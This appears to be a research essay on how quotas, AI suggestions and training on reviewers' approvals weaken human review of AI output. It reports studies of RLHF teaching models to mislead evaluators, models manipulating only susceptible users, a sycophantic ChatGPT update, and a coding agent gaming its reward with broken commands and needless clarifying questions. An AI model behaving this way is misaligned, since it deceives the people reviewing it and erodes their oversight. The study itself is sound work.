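*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift. That is about 19 seconds per item, or 17 with an hour of breaks. The researchers' article *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) reports that moderators must also be at least 95% accurate, which allows up to 75 wrong decisions per shift.

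Moderators coped by favouring items they could judge quickly. One needed four steps to make a post less visible but only two to remove it, so she skipped items flagged for lower visibility. On some platforms, moderators removed such posts instead because that was quicker. Impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The same quota can therefore lead moderators both to leave harmful posts up and to remove posts that should have stayed.

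Some moderation decisions take longer than others, even without AI suggestions. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,854 American adults, with no AI advice and no quota, chose which of two invented posts was more likely to break a content policy. The median decision took 11.2 seconds, but people took 4.5 seconds longer on average when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one. A quota that counts every item equally penalises moderators who take on the harder items.

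Suppose a moderator has a target of 1,500 items in eight hours, and a clear case takes 15 seconds while a difficult one takes 30. The moderator can finish only if no more than 420 items are difficult. If more are difficult, the moderator has to rush, skip some or miss the target.

### What the software adds

Better software can make the quota harder to meet even if it never suggests a decision. If it handles half of the clear cases by itself, difficult cases rise from 28% to 44% of the cases left for reviewers, and reviewing 1,500 items takes nine hours. An employer who keeps the old quota has in effect cut the time available for each difficult case.

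Software that marks suspicious content can also replace the moderator's judgment. Chatterjee and colleagues watched one moderator remove every word a tool had highlighted, without considering the context. Her supervisor had told her to leave none of the highlighted words in place. The researchers found that moderators often followed such cues mechanically when time was short. The quota, the tool and the supervisor's instruction all encouraged her to remove the words, so the case doesn't show how much each contributed. More time might not have helped much, because these tools often separate a post from the conversation around it.

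Other moderators ignore their tools. Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators in 2025 for an article that The Star republished as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. All but one said the AI tools made their work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that she and her colleagues "don't even look at them". A TikTok moderator estimated that his tool failed up to 70% of the time. In one video it pointed to a car's fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour.

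These estimates come from people who fear that AI will replace them, and no one checked the estimates against records. But they show that people can disregard poor drafts. Correcting poor drafts still takes time, as it did for the TikTok moderator, and employers can insist that moderators follow them, as in India. The worry that people will gradually stop checking applies mainly to good suggestions.

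An accuracy target gives moderators another reason to check less as suggestions improve. The table shows how many wrong suggestions a moderator would have to correct to be 95% accurate, assuming they never overrule a correct one.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Catch rate needed for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% |

Once 95% of the AI's suggestions are right, a moderator can meet the accuracy target by accepting all of them unread. The quota rewards this because employers can count decisions more easily than they can measure how carefully moderators make them.

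### Experiments with right and wrong suggestions

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. The researchers asked 50 people, who were not professional moderators, which side they found more credible. Half of them also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had written the suggestions, based on the verdicts and reasons of the site's volunteer reviewers. They used only high-quality suggestions, so the study can't show how people respond to wrong ones. It also measured which side people favoured, not accuracy or decision time.

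The researchers altered the disputes in ten ways, such as adding a threat or an offer of compensation. Without suggestions, five of these changes moved people towards the business, usually the more powerful side. The suggestions weakened four of these effects but strengthened the fifth, an appeal to platform rules. They also created a new effect, in which people tended to favour whichever side cited an outside source.

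The added citations were empty links, and the suggestions didn't take them into account, because the researchers had based the suggestions on the original disputes. Yet one participant trusted the citations more "given the verification by AI". Li and colleagues conclude that people treated the suggestions as "completed verification". A good suggestion can therefore discourage people from checking something it doesn't cover. The exact size of these effects is uncertain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for three different results.

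Calabrese and colleagues tested explanations on 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without help, 800 with a general description of the rule the post seemed to break, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and labelled. In each set, 80% of the posts broke the rules and came with a correct explanation, 10% broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation, and 10% broke no rule but came with an explanation implying that they did.

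The moderators took about 18 seconds per post, close to the pace in India. Highlighting saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the general descriptions saved no time. Neither kind of help significantly changed their accuracy, even on harmless posts or posts with wrong explanations. Calabrese and colleagues do not report separate decision times for posts with right and wrong explanations.

This is encouraging evidence that experienced moderators can use AI help without following its mistakes. But the simulated errors were all false alarms or faulty reasons, so moderators never had to notice a violation the AI had labeled harmless. They also knew the researchers were recording their times. Over 1,500 posts, highlighting would save about half an hour. An employer could leave that time for difficult cases or use it to raise the quota.

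Wrong suggestions did much more damage in an experiment reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026). The 450 participants, ordinary internet users in Germany, had to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. Participants in the two AI groups each judged one illegal post with correct advice and a variant of the same case with advice that pointed to the wrong law.

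| Kind of AI help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The published comparison of decision times covers only correct advice. People did worst when the wrong law was similar to the right one, such as a law against inciting crime instead of one against hate speech.

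On these figures, a single suggestion gives more correct answers overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the small difference between the groups when the AI was right could be due to chance. A platform with a very accurate AI might reasonably choose the single suggestion, since it is also faster.

Human review can make a good AI's results worse. If the AI's single suggestion is wrong 10% of the time, people will fail to correct 54% of those errors, leaving 5.4% of all posts in the wrong category. They will also miscategorize 13.3% of the posts the AI got right, which is another 12% of all posts. In total, about 17% of posts will be wrong, compared with 10% if people accepted every suggestion. These users would improve on the AI only if it were wrong more than about 22% of the time. Professional moderators would probably do better,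 since they know the rules, while these participants had to interpret German criminal law.

These experiments, none of which set a quota, show that a suggestion can mislead people. The Indian moderators' habit of skipping slow items shows that a quota can do harm even without suggestions. To find out whether quotas and suggestions make each other's effects worse, researchers would have to give moderators right and wrong suggestions both with and without a quota.

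### Appeals and reversals

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge platforms' decisions and requires platforms to publish figures on the results. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30%. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025.

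Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Maynard reports a figure of 85.5% for all very large platforms in the second half of the year, but this is based on only 7,770 cases.

A reversal rate covers only the decisions that users appealed, so it can't show how many of all decisions were wrong. Suppose users appeal 1% of a platform's decisions and the platform reverses 39% of those. The error rate across all decisions would be 0.39% if everyone with a good case appealed, but 39% if the appealed decisions were typical. Wrong decisions can also go unappealed because the appeals process doesn't work for the people affected. The digital-rights group EFF cites researchers in Arabic-speaking countries who say that routes to remedy there "have all but collapsed".

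Reversal rates are also hard to compare between platforms. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints and YouTube in 9.6%. YouTube may make better decisions, be more reluctant to reverse its decisions, or receive more baseless complaints. YouTube issued about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that very large platforms reported for manifestly unfounded complaints.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies, accepts appeals against platforms' decisions to leave posts up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of decisions to leave reported hate speech online, according to Page (2026), in *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. This figure covers only decisions that someone cared enough to dispute, so the platforms' overall record is probably better.

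Appeals also create work for moderators. Michael Nkoko, a former moderator for a Meta contractor, told Bloomberg that AI removed posts for reasons that "didn't make sense". The resulting appeals added to his work while his daily quota still applied. Some platforms have fewer people to do this work. The Star reports that X has halved the number of its moderators based in the European Union since 2023, to 1,486.

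These reversal figures can't show whether moderators are checking less, because none of them separates decisions made by software alone from those in which a person accepted or rejected a suggestion. Calabrese and colleagues note that platforms don't publish data on moderators' performance, and no published study appears to follow moderators' catch rates as their tools improve. A platform could measure catch rates by having independent reviewers audit a random sample of posts each month, including posts that nobody appealed.

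## When accepted drafts are used to improve the model

A moderator who accepts a wrong suggestion makes a mistake about one post. If the software's maker then treats that acceptance as proof that the suggestion was right, the mistake can affect later suggestions. AI companies use people's edits, ratings and acceptances to evaluate and train their models.

Measuring usefulness by time saved could cause three problems. The measure may hide errors, because it counts a missed error as a success. It may reward people for missing errors. Training the model on it may also produce errors that are harder for people to see. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

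### From a decision to a score or a reward

When someone reviews a draft, the software can store the draft, the approved version and any rating. A company averages these records over many drafts to get an evaluation score, such as an acceptance rate. It can then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the model, and release the version that scores better.

The company can turn the same records into training data in two common ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it treats each approved text as an example of a good answer and adjusts the AI to make such texts more likely. In reinforcement learning, it converts each decision into a number, called a reward, and adjusts the AI to increase its average reward.

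GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains why the company stopped relying on acceptance rate alone to improve Copilot's code suggestions. GitHub first optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters developers keep, and tests the suggested code before release. Counting kept characters reveals suggestions that developers accept and soon delete, but not faults that nobody notices.

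The coding tool Cursor trains on acceptances directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward for its autocomplete feature. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If developers accept a suggestion with probability *a*, its average reward is:

0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model became less distracting, as intended, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that it wrote better code.

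Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether an edit survives is a better signal than whether someone accepted it, because some faults are discovered only later. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and many bugs take longer to appear.

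### The same model with fewer recorded errors

In the ten-minute note, 10% of the worse drafts had an error, and the doctor caught 80% of the errors when checking carefully and 20% when skimming. Suppose the scribe's model never changes, but the doctor switches from careful checking to skimming and corrects only the errors they notice.

| | Careful checking | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts corrected | 8 | 2 |
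| Drafts recorded as good | 92 | 98 |
| Errors among the drafts recorded as good | 2 (2.2%) | 8 (8.2%) |

A company that counts corrections will conclude that the model has become four times better. If it trains on the drafts recorded as good, nearly four times as large a share of its examples will contain an error. With a draft error rate *p* and a catch rate *d*, that share is:

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*)

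It is slightly higher than the remaining error rate because it leaves out the drafts that reviewers corrected.

An improved model can also look worse when judged by how often reviewers correct its drafts. Suppose a new version makes only 5 errors per hundred drafts, and reviewers go back to checking carefully because the version is new. They will correct 4 drafts in a hundred, twice as many as when they were skimming the worse version's drafts.

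An A/B test avoids this problem if reviewers check both versions equally carefully, because skimming then reduces the number of errors caught in each version by the same proportion. It still fails if one version's errors are harder to spot. Suppose both versions make 10 errors per hundred drafts, and reviewers catch five of the old version's but only two of the new version's. The company will release the new version, and eight errors per hundred drafts will reach the approved work instead of five.

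Skimming can reverse the effect of training on faulty suggestions. Under Cursor's simplified reward, if developers reject the faulty suggestions they notice and accept the rest, a faulty suggestion receives an average reward of 0.75 − *d*, where *d* is the share they notice. If they notice 80%, the average is −0.05, and training makes faulty suggestions slightly less common. If they notice 20%, it is 0.55, and training makes them more common.

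The damage that wrongly approved examples do in practice is less certain. *ContextRL* (2026) fine-tuned models that handle images as well as text on sets of 50,000 answers. Up to 30% of the answers in a set had passed an automatic check despite faulty reasoning or invented content. The set with no such answers produced the largest gains. A rise in the share of wrongly approved examples from 2% to 8% would presumably do less harm than a rise from 0% to 30%.

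*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment close to the fixed-model example. Crowdworkers labelled 200 quotes from community discussions in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The researchers then measured how well GPT-4's labels agreed with each group's, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

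GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 when measured against people who had worked alone, but the same labels scored 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about vaccination. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while people who saw the suggestions found it in 19.

Some of the increase may be genuine, since labelling themes is subjective and a suggestion may have reminded people of a theme they would have missed. Experts might also have resisted the suggestions more than crowdworkers did. But none of the increase came from a better model, because the model hadn't changed. The claim that acceptance can hide errors is well supported. It follows from the arithmetic whenever people miss errors, and the experiment shows how large the distortion can be.

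The claim that the measure rewards people for missing errors is plausible but has less direct support. A reviewer who misses an error finishes sooner and leaves a record of an accepted draft. Whether the reviewer benefits depends on how the employer uses that record. Economic models of pay and effort predict less checking when employers reward speed, and the Indian moderators who skipped slow items show that people respond to quotas. But none of the workplace studies of doctors, translators or programmers compares the share of errors reviewers catch with and without such a reward.

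The measure can reward a tool's developers in the same way. Making errors less noticeable raises the acceptance rate, just as removing them does.

### Learning from doctors' edits

Edits contain more information than acceptances because they show what the reviewer wanted instead. But a model can learn the wrong thing from them. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the scribe company Abridge and two universities, examined 30,000 visits for which clinicians had edited an AI-drafted note. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained a change that nothing in the model's input supported. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned aloud. A model trained to reproduce that note would learn to write test results that its input doesn't contain.

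Their method splits each revision into the smallest changes that each have a single purpose. A language model then labels every change in three ways:

- clinical, if it alters medical content, or non-clinical
- grounded, if the model's input supports it, or ungrounded
- global, if clinicians in general would want it, or personal, such as one doctor's preference for bullet points

The method undoes the ungrounded clinical changes, and in a stricter version the personal ones too. What remains is the text used for training.

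Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits rather than on a working scribe, because real edits aren't publicly available. Three small models drafted hospital discharge summaries from patients' records. GPT-5.5 then simulated a clinician's edits, using the summary a real clinician had written for each patient.

Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the ungrounded edits before training kept much of the improvement with little loss of accuracy. For eight of ten hospital stays, nurse practitioners judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. For nine of the ten, they judged the summary from the model trained on the filtered edits at least as well supported as the original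 model's.

Separating global from personal edits worked poorly. The labels matched the experts' majority view in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The experts were unanimous in 16 of the 25, so the distinction may not be clear enough for any method to draw reliably. Removing the personal edits also removed some that were useful for training.

Filtering edits can't supply corrections that the doctor never made. If a doctor skims past a wrong dose, there is no edit to label, and the wrong dose stays in the training text. The simulated editor worked from a complete clinician-written summary, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when reviewers are careless. The filter could also undo a good correction if it were used on a scribe's drafts. If the speech recognition mishears a drug's name and the doctor fixes it, the transcript doesn't support the fix, so the filter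 could put the wrong name back.

Abridge updates its own product more cautiously. According to Aslim and colleagues, its models "do not update automatically from physician edits". Staff refine the model with clinicians' help, and licensed clinicians then compare notes from the new and current versions without knowing which is which. If the new version passes, Abridge releases it first to a small group of trained users.

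This keeps a busy doctor's unread approvals from directly becoming training data. But doctors' star ratings and comments still guide later changes, and a doctor who misses an error may give the note five stars. Hiding which version produced a note doesn't make its errors easier to see, so the comparison is a much better test if the clinicians check both notes against the recording.

### Training on approval

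*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can make errors harder to see. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually works in three steps. People judge a model's answers, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and they then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings.

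Wen and colleagues tested small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

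For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model based on judgments of similar answers and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
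|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. For a fair comparison, these figures cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%.

People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so less effort doesn't explain the fall. After training, the wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong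 answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for being convincing but not for being correct. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

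Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. Missing text may not fully explain the difference. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in their rerun of the original it had fallen as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

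The criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give the models the text they need, but it matters less for approvals by people who don't check. Wen and colleagues defended omitting the passage by arguing that people with little time can't check a long text either. A reward model without the passage is much like a doctor who approves a note because it reads well. The study still shows that training can make errors harder to see when the approver can't tell whether the output is correct, but not how often this happens in real products.

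Other experiments point in the same direction, though they did not measure catch rates. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and treat the rest normally, so a random spot check would mostly find good behaviour. This experiment did not involve reviewing drafts, but if something similar happened with drafts, reviewers who never check could receive worse ones than careful reviewers do.

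A released product has also gone wrong after training on approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. Some expert testers said before release that it felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It had made several changes at once and says only that the ratings probably contributed. The fault was also excessive agreement rather than a well-hidden error.

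Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem could get worse with each round of training. Tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training makes drafts easier to skim, and reviewers then look even less closely. They have not measured this effect, and no experiment described here follows the same reviewers and model through repeated rounds of training.

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about Composer, because real users are trying to get work done and will object if the model cheats. Their team caught two such problems. Composer had begun to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the team was discarding cases with broken commands instead of penalising them. It also asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since code it didn't write couldn't earn a penalty. The second problem showed up in monitoring as a steep fall in edits. Users wouldn't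 complain about a fault they didn't notice, and it wouldn't cause such a fall, so the training would count it as a success.

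## Ways to keep human review working

Seeded errors can reward careful checking as well as measure it, because the employer knows where each one is.

### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose putting a known error into a share *ρ* of tasks and paying a bonus *b* whenever the reviewer corrects one. The reviewer knows the share and the bonus but not which tasks carry the errors, and so has a reason to check all of them. In the simple case of their model, where effort *e* is the share of errors caught and costs *e*²/2, a little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *ρb*. The reviewer therefore chooses:

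*e* = *ρb*

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this formula. If 5% of tasks contain a seeded error and the bonus is 10 units, effort is 0.5. The employer then pays the bonus on half of the seeded tasks, which costs an average of 0.25 units per task. If the employer instead paid for correct work and 1% of drafts were wrong, getting the same effort would cost nearly 50 units per draft.

Seeding 1% of tasks and paying a bonus of 50 would produce the same effort at the same average cost. Fewer seeds waste less of the reviewer's time, but a reviewer who dislikes risk will value a large, rare bonus at less than its average payout.

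The scheme makes careful checking affordable, but not always worth the money. The employer in this example pays just over 50 units for each genuine error caught at a draft error rate of 1%, and more than 500 at 0.1%. If an error would do less harm than it costs to catch, the employer should let the reviewer check less.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers who behave as the model assumes. In those simulations, the scheme cut the budget needed for an equally precise statistical estimate by 70 to 80%. Real reviewers might misjudge how common the seeds are or find ways to collect the bonus without checking. In a yes-or-no task, such as approving an agent's commands, a reviewer could earn every bonus by refusing everything, so the employer would also have to penalise false alarms.

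Seeded errors also have to look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering a correct draft or reusing past mistakes that a reviewer corrected. Altering a draft is easy but may introduce errors the AI would never make. Past mistakes are real but include only errors that someone noticed, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of them than of the errors that usually get through.

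Many airports already use seeded errors. Their software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags, then tells security officers whether they spotted the weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

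Fifty-one officers at that airport then rated 600 of the planted images for realism. They judged that 34% either had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the software had placed the weapon in a bag and 65% when it had used a tray of loose items. If officers learn to recognise fakes, their catch rate will overstate how well they find real weapons, and they may start looking for signs of fakery rather than for weapons.

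Planted images may also counteract the rare-target effect. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulated surveillance task in which people missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and a smaller share when threats were more common. If 1% of an AI's drafts are wrong and an employer plants errors in another 5%, about 6% of the drafts reviewers read will contain an error. Reviewers will probably also raise more false alarms, since people who expect more errors are readier to report one.

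Planting errors is riskier in medical notes than in weapons screening, because a planted weapon is only an image on a screen, while a planted dose could end up in a patient's record. Suppose a clinic plants errors in 5% of its 500 monthly notes, 1% of the other drafts are wrong, and doctors catch half of each kind. Each month they would sign about 12 notes with planted errors and 2 with genuine ones. The software would have to remove every missed planted error before a colleague or patient could act on the note, and before the scribe's maker could use it for training. Using notes of invented visits wouldn't solve the problem, because doctors would know that the visits never happened. Translation agencies and software companies can more easily plant errors in copies that never reach a customer.

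### Pointing to likely errors

Software can instead mark the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong. Sarti and colleagues tested this in their translation experiment, which involved 42 professionals. Six of them prepared reference corrections, 24 did the main post-editing task, and 12 assessed the results. The 24 formed four groups, each with three people working in Italian and three in Dutch. One group had no highlights. The others saw highlights based on one of these sources:

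- words that at least two of the three translators who prepared the reference corrections had changed
- the predictions of a model trained on errors that people had marked
- the translation system's own uncertainty about each word

| Source of highlights | Text changed, Italian | Text changed, Dutch | Changes inside highlights, Italian | Changes inside highlights, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | – | – |
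| Other translators | 12% | 10% | 45% | 53% |
| Trained model | 16% | 9% | 22% | 33% |
| System's uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 21% | 36% |

Highlights more than doubled the amount of editing in Italian but reduced it by about a third in Dutch. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of the translators given highlights were slower on medical texts, and some took twice as long. The same proportion were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term may lead a translator to check terminology, while style problems are quick to fix.

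Overall quality scores differed little between groups, but translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of the 13 planted errors. Yet most of the translators said the highlights had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors, and several found them distracting. A company that asked its translators whether to keep the feature would probably drop it.

The highlights based on uncertainty covered all the planted errors in both languages. That result may overstate how well the method works, because people wrote those errors and they could easily produce high uncertainty in the system. The system may show little uncertainty about its own mistakes.

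Highlights can also draw attention away from everything else. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors without highlights. With them, the reviewer catches 90% of the highlighted errors but only 20% of the rest. If the highlights cover 60% of errors, the overall catch rate rises to 62%, but if they cover only 40%, it falls to 48%, which is worse than having no highlights. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, most translators kept looking elsewhere, since about half or more of their changes fell outside the highlights. Moderators who have only seconds per item may not look beyond the highlights.

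### Links to the source and judging first

Some scribes link draft notes to their transcripts, which makes statements quicker to check and can make review both faster and more accurate. In Lijo's search model, if 2% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error, the reviewer should spend about 4.3 minutes on each draft and will catch 58% of the errors. If links cut the average search to one minute, the reviewer should spend 2.5 minutes and will catch 92%.

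Links from a note to its transcript help reviewers only if the transcript is reliable. If the speech recognition misheard a drug's name, the link will lead to the same wrong name in the transcript. Links also can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. Some readers may take a link as proof and never open it. The studies of scribes did not measure whether doctors who use links catch more errors.

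Another approach is to ask people for their own judgment before they see the AI's. A doctor could note the diagnosis and any change in medication before opening the draft, then look for differences. This could reveal something the draft left out, which links can't do. Holstein and colleagues list such prompts among several methods that have shown promise in earlier research, but note that people still rely too much on AI.

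Asking for a full independent answer would remove most of the time saved, since the doctor would have to write the note. With careful checking, the saving on the ten-minute note is 6 minutes, and thirty seconds of jotting would reduce it to 5.5. The doctor would have to jot things down while the visit was fresh, and would catch only errors in what they chose to write down.

### Bonuses for independent judgment

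The image-classification experiment by Holstein and colleagues shows that changing incentives has promise but also a drawback. Its three groups differed in the bonuses offered for independent answers, and each had five minutes to classify 30 images.

| Bonus for independent answers | Images finished | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to answer alone but gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
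| None | 25.4 | 64.3% | 50.5% | 17.3% |
| On every image | 26.9 | 63.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% |
| Only where the AI had low confidence | 23.6 | 65.3% | 19.9% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. However, some participants collected the money by choosing to answer alone and then copying what the AI had told them, and several admitted to it. Not every matching answer was copied, because a person who works out the right answer will often agree with the AI.

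The gain in accuracy is much less certain. The targeted bonus improved accuracy by one point, which is less than a tenth of the usual spread between participants, and with 60 people per group a difference that small could easily be chance. Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant, but their test probably counted its statistical weights as extra participants. The bonus seemed to help more on images where people usually beat the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, but the same doubt applies.

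People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a heavier mental load. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct answers and 8.2 wrong ones in five minutes, compared with 16.3 and 9.1 for the group without a bonus. An employer would therefore give up about one correct answer for each wrong one avoided, which could be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for photo labels.

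A targeted bonus also pays people to check the wrong drafts if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the employer chooses which drafts contain them.

### Matching review to the stakes

An employer can also set a rule that gives more review time to drafts where an error is likely or would be harmful. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 100 notes change a patient's medication. Of these 10 drafts, 5% have an error, and missing one does harm worth 1,000 minutes. Of the other 90, 2% have an error, and missing one does harm worth 50 minutes. As in the ten-minute note, a careful check takes 3 minutes longer than a quick read and catches another 60% of errors.

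Checking all 100 notes carefully takes an extra 300 minutes and prevents harm worth 354. Checking only the 10 medication notes carefully takes an extra 30 minutes and prevents harm worth 300. Checking the other 90 carefully would take 270 more minutes and prevent harm worth only 54, so the clinic should spend that time on something else.

Sorting notes by risk can miss omissions. If a draft leaves out a new prescription, software that looks for medication changes will put the note in the low-risk group, where a quick read is least likely to catch the error. The clinic therefore needs to audit a random sample of low-risk notes. It also shouldn't leave the sorting entirely to individual reviewers, since Wu and colleagues found in their survey that developers of safety-critical systems were less careful than other developers about most kinds of agent action.

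People can oversee low-stakes drafts without reviewing each one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases and changes the system or the way people work. A company could let routine translations go out unread while a specialist examines a sample each week. The specialist would find recurring faults, but too late to help customers who had already received a bad translation.

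### Limiting volume

Reviewers who have too many drafts will check them less thoroughly even if the employer pays them well and tells them which ones matter. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit as a simple inequality. If *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the time reviewers have, proper review is possible only when:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Some of the best evidence that reviewers need enough time for each case comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions gave them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The length of a shift also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of airport officers whose detection of planted images began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, then fell faster as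 the shift went on. Breaks can partly restore detection.

Adding reviewers helps for a while. If the work grows by a fraction *g* each year and reviewers start with *s* times the time they need, a fixed staff runs out of time after:

ln(*s*)/ln(1 + *g*) years

At 30% annual growth, doubling the staff postpones that point by 2.6 years. Cutting growth to 15% roughly doubles the remaining time. Adding reviewers can also move the shortage to a later stage of review. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of senior researchers who weigh the reviews rose by only 32%, so each handled an average of 14.1 papers instead of 11.6.

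Some institutions now limit submissions. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that one large preprint server restricted each person to two submissions a month in 2026. Limits on the number of items encourage people to make each item bigger, so the paper proposes basing limits on features that software can count, such as the pages, claims and references in a patent application. A software team could limit changed lines instead of pull requests. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.

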